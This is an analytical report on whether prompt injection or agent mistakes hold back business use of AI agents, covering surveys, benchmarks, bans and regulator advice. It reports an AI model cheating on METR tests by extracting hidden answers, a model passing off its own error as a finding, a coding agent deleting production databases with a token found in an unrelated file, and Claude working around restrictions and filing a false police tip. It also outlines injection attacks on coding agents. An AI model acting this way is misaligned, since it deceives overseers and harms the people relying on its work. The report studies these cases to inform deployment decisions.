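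Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up no more than a few per cent. Counting tool calls overstates the lead of coding agents, because one coding job can involve hundreds of small calls, but the gap is wide. It may be growing, as Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

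Surveys of companies show a smaller lead for coding agents. In McKinsey's survey, about two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling coding agents, and a similar share said it was scaling other agents. Of the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 44% were in finance and banking, almost as many as in technology (48%). Several of the researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which may have drawn in more respondents from finance.

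Outside coding, agents tend to have either autonomy or sensitive access, but not both. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Agents that watched an email inbox and alerted staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk, which is high for this dataset, but 3.2 for autonomy, because someone had asked for each record. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were tests.

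That is roughly the pattern that Meta's Rule of Two would produce if companies followed it. Some companies have formal rules of this kind. In KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, 60% of American organisations said they did not let agents access sensitive data without human oversight. By September 2026, 49% had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not make decisions alone. As with read-only agents, these limits could be meant to prevent mistakes as much as attacks.

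### What companies name as obstacles

Respondents asked directly about obstacles give very different top answers from one survey to the next. In its longer survey, one of the few official sources, the Census Bureau asked businesses with no plans to use AI why they had none. Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, reports the answers for that state, and the North Carolina Department of Commerce adds a few more categories. The table compares these with answers from companies, developers and security staff in other surveys.

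| Survey | Who answered, and when | What it asked | Leading answers | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, reported by Smith | North Carolina businesses not planning to use AI, November 2025 to February 2026 | Why they do not plan to use AI | Not applicable 63%, lack of knowledge 22%, privacy or security 22%, immature technology 13%, cost 7%, skills 6% | US government |
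| Pan and colleagues | 29 teams with agents in production or pilots, July to October 2025 | Which kind of challenge is greatest in building or running the agent | Technical performance 38%, compliance and user trust 17%, transparency and governance 3% | Mostly university researchers, with gifts from firms including Amazon, Google and IBM |
| KPMG, global | 2,110 senior leaders, first quarter of 2026 | Barriers to scaling AI | Privacy and cybersecurity 42%, data quality 34%, then regulatory uncertainty | KPMG, which sells advice on AI |
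| KPMG, global | 2,145 senior leaders, second quarter of 2026 | Factors of "great concern" for AI strategy | Security, privacy and risk 33%, pressure to show value 24%, the economy 24%, access to cheaper models 22% | KPMG |
| KPMG, United States | Business leaders, first quarter of 2026 | Barriers to demonstrating a return on AI | Difficulty scaling 65%, skills gaps 62% | KPMG |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People at organisations that use AI, May to June 2026 | Whether running costs have limited the use of AI | Yes 20% | McKinsey, which sells advice on AI |
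| NeuralTrust | Security chiefs, 2026 edition | Risks of AI agents | Prompt injection 58%, unauthorised actions 47% | NeuralTrust, which sells security for agents |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the survey questions are worded. In early 2026, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) found that American respondents named difficulty scaling and a lack of skills as the main barriers to showing a return. In the same round, 91% said that security, privacy and risk influenced their AI strategy, more than named any other factor. Leaders can worry most about security even when their projects stall because nobody knows how to fit an agent into the work.

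"Security" also covers much more than prompt injection. KPMG's global survey combines data security, privacy and risk in one answer. A leader might choose it for fear that an AI provider will keep customers' records, or that an assistant will show staff each other's salaries. Even complete resistance to injection would solve neither problem. So better resistance would reassure an unknown, possibly small, share of the 42% who named privacy and cybersecurity as a barrier to scaling AI.

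Pan and colleagues' categories have the opposite problem, because they split security between categories. Defence against manipulation falls under "system integration and validation", along with testing and connections to old software, while privacy falls under compliance. The published shares imply that at most about a quarter of the 29 teams ranked system integration and validation first. Even if all of those teams had injection in mind, more teams ranked technical performance first. That category is also broad, covering speed and computing costs as well as reliability. With only 29 answers, a handful of teams could have changed the order.

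Respondents who have never used AI are partly guessing about what would hold them back. Only 7% of the North Carolina businesses with no plans for AI called it too expensive. Among organisations that use AI, 20% told McKinsey that running costs had limited their use, and in KPMG's global survey 49% had delayed or scaled back agents when costs began to outweigh benefits. The most successful users in McKinsey's survey were about three times as likely as the others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents, so companies apparently discover the cost by using agents heavily. Non-adopters may be just as wrong about security, whether they overestimate or underestimate the obstacle. Security hardly matters yet for most of them, since 63% see no use for AI in their business.

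Some surveys about security concerns come from companies that sell security. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published results from the security company Darktrace in which 92% of security leaders were concerned about AI agents. Such a high figure doesn't show how this concern compares with concerns about cost or reliability. The leaders' top worry, at 61%, was exposure of sensitive data, which can result from prompt injection or from an employee's carelessness.

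NeuralTrust found that 68% of the agent security incidents in its survey involved prompt injection. Of the organisations affected by incidents, 40% estimated their losses at $1 million to $10 million and 13% at more than that, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents*. If those estimates are accurate, companies are keeping most of their losses private, because the public record shows nothing on that scale. But few of NeuralTrust's respondents had agents in production, so the percentages may be based on a small number of companies, and outsiders cannot check the estimates.

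KPMG's 49% is unusual because it records something companies did, and it seems to favour cost as the binding constraint. However, the question was about costs outweighing benefits, which would include agents whose mistakes take staff too long to correct, so some of these cases are failures of reliability. No survey in the table measures how many companies delayed or scaled back an agent because of injection, so there is no equivalent figure to compare with the 49%.

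Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the share of KPMG's global respondents with great concern about security stayed at 33%, while every other concern on the list rose by four to seven percentage points. Over the same period, the share of organisations at the stage of embedding AI across the business rose from 13% to 22%. This growth came without any drop in concern about security, which suggests that security was not what had kept AI from spreading more widely, at least in those companies. These figures don't show how much the companies let their agents do.

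### What companies do about injection

In the NeuralTrust survey, 58% of respondents named prompt injection as a risk, but only 19% tested their AI systems with simulated attacks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 39% named the risk but did no such testing. More general measures were more common, with 42% monitoring what agents did, 38% controlling agents' access and 31% using tools that look for data leaving the company. A quarter had no controls specific to AI. One might expect companies to spend heavily on defences against injection if it were holding them back.

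Only 14% of these organisations had agents in production, so most had little to protect and were not necessarily complacent. More of them were running simulated attacks than had an agent that real attackers could reach. A company still planning its first agent can sincerely call injection a serious risk and have no reason to buy anything yet.

Other surveys do show lax practice. The news site TechInformed reports that in one survey, 45% of organisations had written policies on AI security and only 14% enforced and audited them. In another, by the security company Proofpoint, 76% of more than 1,400 security professionals said in January 2026 that their organisation was piloting or rolling out autonomous agents. TechInformed says the AI systems in that survey already handle customer support, draft emails and summarise workplace chats; much of the text in customer support and email comes from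 strangers.

Low spending would be a misleading measure of concern in any case, because the cheapest defence is to keep an agent's access narrow. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed relied on this kind of restriction. A company that restricts access loses the work that an agent with wider access would have done, but that loss doesn't appear in its security budget. A small budget for injection defences may therefore mean that a company doesn't care much about injection, or that it has given up the uses in which injection would matter.

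Growing confidence is equally ambiguous. In September 2026, 73% of KPMG's American respondents felt able to manage the risks of AI at scale, up from 57% a quarter earlier. Confidence could be leading companies to use agents more widely, or using AI could be making them more confident. According to KPMG figures quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, only 20% of organisations still experimenting with AI felt confident about its risks, against 49% of the most advanced. KPMG's explanation, that companies build up their controls as they use AI, supports the second reading.

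Some employees start using AI before their company does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of American firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures were 41% and 32%. Early adoption by staff explains some of the difference. The figures don't measure forbidden use, because businesses answered the questions themselves and could report only the use they knew about. They also cover all kinds of AI, mostly chatbots for writing and looking things up, which could do far less damage than an agent connected to a work mailbox.

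### Do agents do best where they read little from strangers?

The camels-and-hippos test does not rely on people's stated reasons. If injection were the binding constraint, agents should have spread fastest in work that involves little text from outsiders. Some figures fit this prediction. IT and knowledge management, where McKinsey's respondents most often scale agents, deal largely with a company's own systems and documents. In the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 52% of the main users were employees and 40% were outside customers. Several teams they interviewed said they had started with employees to reduce reliability and security risks.

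These cases can't distinguish between the two explanations, because mistakes also matter less inside a company. An employee who gets a wrong answer from the staff manual can ask a colleague, but a customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund may hold the company to it. Better evidence would come from agents that are exposed to outsiders but do work that is easy to check, or that have little exposure but do work that is hard to check.

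Coding agents are exposed to prompt injection because they often read public documentation, other people's software packages and bug reports from strangers, and can usually run commands. Researchers hijacked several coding agents on GitHub through outsiders' comments, and an attacker reached Cline's users through its bug reports. Yet coding agents are the most heavily used of all agents. If injection were the main limit on adoption, they should be rarer than agents that only search a company's files. Pan and colleagues point out that software is one of the few fields in which an agent's work can be checked quickly, by compiling the code and running tests. Programmers also built the first agents, and built them for their own use.

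By contrast, factory systems read few emails from strangers, so fear of injection should not hold agents back much in manufacturing. But a mistake can stop a production line, and much of the work is physical. Only 3% of McKinsey's respondents report scaling agents in manufacturing, the lowest share of any function.

Both cases suggest that agents have spread where people can use them easily and catch their errors, and that exposure to hostile text has mattered less. However, this evidence comes from only two fields and is about how widely agents are used. Usage figures also don't distinguish coding agents that work only on private code from those that browse freely.

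On depth, none of the surveys compares agents doing the same task on internal and external documents, such as invoices. The closest evidence is Pan and colleagues' description of agents that serve people outside the company, which worked under especially tight limits. These agents could search only chosen collections of documents, followed fixed sequences of actions and needed a person's approval at critical steps. Pan and colleagues attribute these limits to concerns about trust and the economic consequences of a failure, which would apply to an honest mistake as much as to an attack.

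## Do capability and reliability limit agents first?

If companies limit their agents mainly because of mistakes the agents make without being attacked, they would keep those limits even if attacks stopped. An agent lacks capability if it can't do a job at all, and lacks reliability if it can do the job but doesn't get it right every time. A company can still use an unreliable agent if someone checks the results, but it can't leave the agent to work alone.

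### What the best models can do at work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on work its staff do. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

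A score of 65% does not mean a model can take over two-thirds of the work. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A manager would have had to examine the set-up to notice the error, and that checking takes much of the time that delegating was supposed to save.

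Newer models have not changed this conclusion. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability.

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the average score down. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work, so in this case, at least, adoption followed soon after the model became good enough.

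METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. The horizon describes the task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimate of about 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The horizon has doubled roughly every 129 days.

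METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its test set contained so few long tasks. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. An employer would have a similar problem with such an agent, because the agent's report that it had finished would not show that it had done the work properly.

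The trend itself is better supported. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs are messier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates METR's measurements, which now include longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly on work that software can check but did worse on tasks requiring judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable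 Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

Results from simulated office work are similar. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of nine-hour workdays in which duties changed and the agent had to follow the organisation's rules. Of the 18 models tested, 13 completed fewer than 20%. A company running one of those 13 has a capability problem that better resistance to injection wouldn't solve. Fable 5.2's problem is closer to reliability, since it completes most workdays but fails about three in ten.

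### How small errors add up

Single attempts make models look more dependable than they are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on this stricter measure, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

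Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail on simple questions in general. It also tests single answers, not agents. However, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a bad sign for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this kind of work, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

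Errors matter more to an agent than to a chatbot because an agent takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the rest. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake, the chance of finishing *n* steps correctly is

(1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
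| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Errors compound across steps, so an agent that is 99% reliable at each step will fail most 100-step jobs. This could explain why Pan and colleagues found that most agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

The formula underestimates how often an agent will finish a job if it can catch its own mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it finishes 90% of 100-step jobs. A coding agent can catch errors by running tests, but an agent negotiating with a supplier learns of a mistake only if the supplier objects.

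METR's data show another way in which the formula is too simple. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task at which an agent should succeed four times in five. If errors occurred at a constant rate over time, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1. In Metavert's table, it is between a quarter and a tenth. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours and a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours.

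This is probably because models fail at some tasks no matter how short they are. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company can therefore test an agent on each kind of job and use it only for the kinds it always gets right. For the same reason, an agent's average success rate is a poor guide to whether a particular company can rely on it.

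Unsupervised work with money or customer records might require success 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more short tasks to measure one. Extending the curve through the two published figures for Mythos Preview gives a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. At METR's doubling rate, that would have grown to roughly 12 minutes by December.

These numbers are very rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI models, the difficulty of METR's tasks hardly changes as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so a simple curve is least reliable in that range. The true 99% horizon could be well above or below 12 minutes. It is still likely to be far shorter than the horizons that make headlines, and it matters more to an employer deciding whether to remove a person from the process.

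### Damage with no attacker

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production databases, which held the live data its customers depended on, even though nobody had attacked the company. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing routine work when it ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too, but the hosting company later recovered the data.

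In October, Anthropic described a broader set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and staff use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

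In one of those cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". If a leading AI developer took that long to detect and report its own model's action, an ordinary company could easily miss a less conspicuous one.

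An agent's mistakes and attacks on it differ in how often they happen and how much damage they do. The agent in the earlier example reads 50,000 outside items a year, and the company suffers one $500,000 compromise a decade. If the agent also mishandles 1% of honest items, it makes about 500 mistakes a year. At $100 each, they cost $50,000 a year, the same as the expected loss from attacks. But staff would see mistakes nearly every working day and might never see an attack, so mistakes would probably affect their trust in the agent more.

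Most mistakes do little harm because an accident is rarely the most harmful thing the agent could do, which is what an attacker looks for. But it is risky to rely on this difference, because an agent with enough access can do something disastrous by chance, as in the PocketOS case.

Developers are working to reduce such behaviour. OpenAI reports that, on computer tasks chosen to provoke unintended outcomes, GPT-6 Astra caused fewer than any other leading model the company tested. It did better still with the extra safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and the tests did not measure resistance to prompt injection.

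### Telling an accident from an attack

Suppose Priya, the bookseller, finds that her agent has deleted her supplier records. According to its log, the agent opened thirty emails and a web page, then issued a delete command with its own valid login. The command would look the same whether the agent had misunderstood her, followed advice on the web page that was written in good faith for a different situation, or obeyed an injection in one of the emails.

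To find out, she would need a copy of everything the agent read, including the web page as it was at the time. She could then rerun the session many times with and without a suspicious passage. If the agent deleted the records in eight of twenty runs with the passage and in none without it, the passage probably caused the deletion. Few small businesses could do this. Asking the agent why it deleted the records would not establish the cause, because its answer is newly generated text and may not reflect the real reason.

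This uncertainty affects the forecast question, which depends partly on the reasons companies give for withholding full access. Some companies that cite errors as their main reason may have been attacked without knowing it. Others may blame hackers for an agent's own error, especially if that is less embarrassing.

Priya can protect herself without knowing whether a misunderstanding or an injection caused the deletion. If the agent had no permission to delete records, neither could have removed them. Logs help her discover the damage, and she can repair it by rolling back to an earlier state. Limiting the token to its intended purpose and storing backups elsewhere would have protected PocketOS from an attacker as well as from its own agent.

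These protections guard against both injection and the agent's own mistakes. Even if injection were solved, a sensible company would keep them, including narrow permissions, until the agent made fewer mistakes.

Rollback works better against accidents than against theft, though. It can restore deleted files or a corrupted database, but it cannot make copied secrets private again, and it often cannot recover money sent to a criminal. As more companies make their agents' actions reversible, ordinary mistakes will become easier to tolerate, and theft will make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

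### Cost, old systems, law and habit

The most capable models are expensive to run. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) describes measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on a set of benchmarks. That is cheap for work that would take a lawyer an afternoon, but at that price the example company's 50,000 items would cost $1.3 million a year, for an agent worth $200,000. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

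Cost is unlikely to be the main limit on depth, however, because companies have cheaper options. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges Fable 5.2 no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and notes that it costs considerably less than Fable 5.1 did. High running costs also discourage both supervised and unsupervised use, so they don't explain why a company already paying for an agent requires a person to approve its actions. If anything, they are a reason to remove that person and save the wages.

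Old software is a harder obstacle to overcome. If a company's refund system has no connection for other programs, the company can pay for one or have the agent work through the screen as an employee would. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra still earned less than three-quarters of the maximum score and took about 40 minutes per task. Screen-based agents are also harder to protect with rules about particular actions, so poor integration makes both mistakes and injection more damaging.

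Companies are also responsible for what their software tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. No attacker was involved. A customer who loses money because an agent was hijacked may have a similar claim, although the company might have a better defence if it had taken reasonable precautions against criminals. Greater reliability would probably reduce this liability more than better security would, because mistakes are much more common than hijackings.

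Habit and organisation also slow adoption. Companies have to decide which jobs to hand over, rewrite procedures and name a person responsible when the agent fails, which may partly explain the difficulty with scaling that KPMG's respondents reported. If reorganisation is the main limit, neither safer nor more capable models will quickly change how much access agents have. But these delays should shrink as companies copy each other, whereas defending against injection may not get easier with experience.

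### Does greater ability make security matter more?

The argument for expecting prompt injection to become the binding constraint later extends the earlier example of the unreliable agent, which became worth running once its mistakes cost less. Suppose an agent could do work worth $600,000 a year, and each generation of models halves the cost of its mistakes. Suppose also that attackers improve as fast as defenders, so expected losses from attacks stay the same. The table compares moderate access, where those losses are $300,000 a year, with deep access, where they are $900,000. All the figures are invented.

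| Model | Cost of mistakes | Value before attacks | Value with moderate access | Value with deep access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | $800,000 | −$200,000 | −$500,000 | −$1,100,000 |
| Second generation | $400,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 | −$700,000 |
| Third generation | $200,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | −$500,000 |
| No mistakes at all | $0 | $600,000 | $300,000 | −$300,000 |

Injection first matters with the second generation, when it prevents the company from granting moderate access. The third generation is valuable enough that the company grants moderate access and tolerates the losses, even though attacks are no less successful than before. Greater reliability can therefore expose injection as an obstacle, but it can also remove that obstacle.

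With deep access, even a perfectly reliable agent would not be worth running, because the $900,000 of expected losses from injection would exceed the full value of its work. Only a lower attack success rate or a design that limited the damage would change the decision. In practice, deep access would also make the agent's work more valuable, but where the possible loss grows faster than that value, injection will eventually be the limit that remains.

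Resistance to prompt injection seems to need its own training, which weakens the argument that more capable models will also resist injection better and so loosen both limits together. Claude Opus 5 did resist better than its predecessor, but the cheaper Sonnet 5 resisted a strong attacker better than Opus 5 did. Developers will keep investing in that training only while customers care about resistance. Attackers can also use more capable models to write and test injections.

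Greater capability helps security indirectly, because tests of FIDES suggested that better planners get more done within a restrictive design. But it also encourages companies to assign longer and less predictable jobs, in which an agent reads more outside text and has to change its plan as it goes. Restrictive designs such as CaMeL and Progent did worst on such jobs.

If this reasoning is right, prompt injection should become the binding constraint in coding first. Models are at their best in coding, and automatic tests catch many of their mistakes. Those tests offer little protection against an attacker, because a hijacked agent can write code that passes them all and still send a password to a stranger. So far, developers have given coding agents more freedom as the agents have improved, despite repeated demonstrations of attacks. In most other office work, agents still make too many mistakes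 for companies to let them work unsupervised.

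## Who has restricted agents on security grounds?

Several organisations have banned an agent outright and given security as the reason, which is a clearer choice than only supervising it. But besides prompt injection, "security" can cover employees sending secrets to an outside service, or a government's wish to control its country's data. One way to test whether injection is the reason for a restriction is to ask whether the organisation would lift it if injection stopped working. Most of the restrictions announced since late 2025 would probably stay, at least in part.

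### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

AI browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, include an assistant that can read web pages and act on them for the user. In December 2025 the advisory firm Gartner told companies' security chiefs to block all such browsers "in the foreseeable future", according to Thurrott's *Gartner*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists six of the risks behind this advice. Two involve an attacker: indirect prompt injection and phishing sites that trick the browser into giving away a password. The other four can occur without one. The agent may reason badly or book the wrong flights, the browser may send confidential data to an AI provider's servers, and employees may have the agent complete their security training for them.

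Gartner warned that agents' erroneous actions would remain a concern, and that organisations with little tolerance for risk might need to block AI browsers for longer. Better resistance to injection would therefore not have been enough to end its advice to block them.

It is unclear how many companies followed Gartner's advice. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, objected that blanket bans are rarely sustainable and said companies should instead assess the AI service behind each browser. Later test results partly support him, because some models resisted injection far better than others, and a ban on every AI browser ignores those differences.

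### Bans on OpenClaw

The best-known bans are on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that often has access to its owner's email and files. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun restricted its use at work in February 2026. Kakao's restriction covered its internal network and work devices, and a representative said it was meant to protect the company's information assets.

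That reason fits both an injection that steals files and an employee carelessly connecting those files to an outside service. Seo describes the notices as the first formal company bans on a particular AI tool in South Korea since those on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, a year earlier. Organisations had restricted DeepSeek over general cybersecurity concerns and leaks of personal data. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* also attributes the OpenClaw bans to fears that sensitive information would leak into external systems. It adds that use of OpenClaw kept growing despite the warnings, though not necessarily inside those three companies.

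China's restrictions covered far more organisations. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. This account comes from a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, which The Star carried as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Parashuraman's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

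The notices varied in strictness. Some barred employees from installing OpenClaw even on personal phones that used the company's network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Others only required advance approval. Because the authorities issued the notices privately, outsiders can't easily tell whether they still apply.

The reported reasons are more closely related to prompt injection than Kakao's were. The Star mentions OpenClaw's broad access to private data and its ability to communicate externally, which are two parts of the lethal trifecta. But it also cites Xi Jinping's treatment of data as a national security matter and official concern about losing control of a powerful technology, both of which would remain even if OpenClaw resisted every injection.

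Other parts of the Chinese state were promoting OpenClaw at the same time. Agencies in cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to start-ups building on it, while Tencent and Alibaba released versions advertised as simple to install. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines, and the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

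The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* adds that several schools banned OpenClaw, and that the national cyber emergency team wrote a usage guide for everyone from ordinary users to cloud providers. It also describes "lobster victims" (OpenClaw's mascot is a lobster), whose agents had deleted documents or disobeyed orders. These incidents sound more like malfunctions than attacks.

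So China tried to keep OpenClaw away from its most sensitive data while encouraging its use elsewhere. We would expect this if security limits how deeply agents are used more than how widely. But state banks and ministries are also where an agent's mistakes would do the most harm even without an attack, so the pattern doesn't show that prompt injection in particular was the reason for the restrictions.

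### Banks that cut off an AI model for other reasons

A bank may block an AI product for reasons that have little to do with attacks. JPMorganChase cut off its Hong Kong staff from Claude, after Goldman Sachs took a similar step in April. American Banker's *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* reports that JPMorganChase cited licensing and terms of service, and describes the decision as part of a wider trend of banks and AI companies responding to governments' national security concerns. Prompt injection is also an unlikely reason for a block in Hong Kong, because a hostile email can hijack an agent just as easily in New York.

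Public cases of a bank, hospital or government department withdrawing an approved agent because of prompt injection are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that injection matters little to these organisations, because one that never gave an agent access has nothing to withdraw and no reason to announce anything.

### Official advice and legal duties

The strictest official advice comes from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering simpler solutions, including eliminating a low-value process instead of automating it.

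An organisation that took the agencies' advice literally could not give an agent full access as the forecast question defines it, and would have to avoid the high and critical tiers that Syed and colleagues describe. Many organisations had already given agents more access than the agencies advise, including most of the teams that told Pan and colleagues what data their agents retrieved.

Prompt injection is only one of the agencies' concerns. They sort the risks into excessive privileges, insecure design, unexpected behaviour, connections between components, and difficulty in establishing who or what caused an action. In one of their scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's powers and approves payments, all without needing prompt injection, and the activity looks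 legitimate in the logs.

The agencies recommend filters to catch prompt injection but expect controls on an agent's inputs to reduce the common risks only partially. They want a person to approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions count as high-impact. They also recommend widening an agent's access in stages and narrowing it after failures.

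The agencies would probably keep this advice even if prompt injection were solved. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice for individuals, after an incident that it linked to misaligned goals and unintended behaviour.

The agencies also refer organisations to work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its guidance on zero trust. Under zero trust, a system checks each request, even when it comes from inside the organisation's network. The system would therefore check an agent's permissions at every sensitive action, instead of once at start-up. NIST's guidance predates the current generation of agents and is voluntary for most private companies.

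Supervisors have more power over the firms they regulate. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed a group of large firms in late 2025 and wrote to the whole industry on 30 April 2026. APRA (2026) named prompt injection among the common ways of attacking AI systems, along with data leaks, insecure connections and the manipulation of autonomous agents. It also found that firms had not adjusted their identity and access management systems for agents.

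*APRA's AI letter* (Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) describes the letter as the regulator's first published expectations specific to AI. The letter applies existing standards to AI and does not prohibit any kind of agent. The table separates what firms must do from what the authorities recommend.

| Request | Source | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Six cybersecurity agencies | Advice |
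| Never give an agent broad or unrestricted access | Six cybersecurity agencies | Advice |
| Have a person approve high-impact actions | Six cybersecurity agencies | Advice |
| Manage AI risks in proportion to the firm's size and complexity | APRA | Duty, with possible enforcement |
| Control what agents can do, and test AI-written code for security | APRA | Expectation that guides supervision |
| Involve people in high-risk decisions, and keep a fallback where AI supports critical operations | APRA | Expectation that guides supervision |

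APRA did not try to stop firms from using AI in sensitive work. In its review, it found firms trialling or introducing AI in claims handling, loan applications and dealings with customers, and it warned in its letter that failing to embrace AI could put a business at a disadvantage. Australia's markets regulator took a similar view of firms' weak controls in its own open letter on 8 May, according to Sparke Helmore's *APRA's call to action on AI governance*.

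In the deployment rule, supervision of this kind mainly lowers *V*, the agent's value before attacks, because a bank has to pay for testing, monitoring and staff who understand the system. A bank that considered the risk of injection acceptable could still decide against an agent because of the cost of showing that it is safe. Lower attack success rates would help such a bank only if they also made it cheaper to satisfy the supervisor.

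### Do people work round the restrictions?

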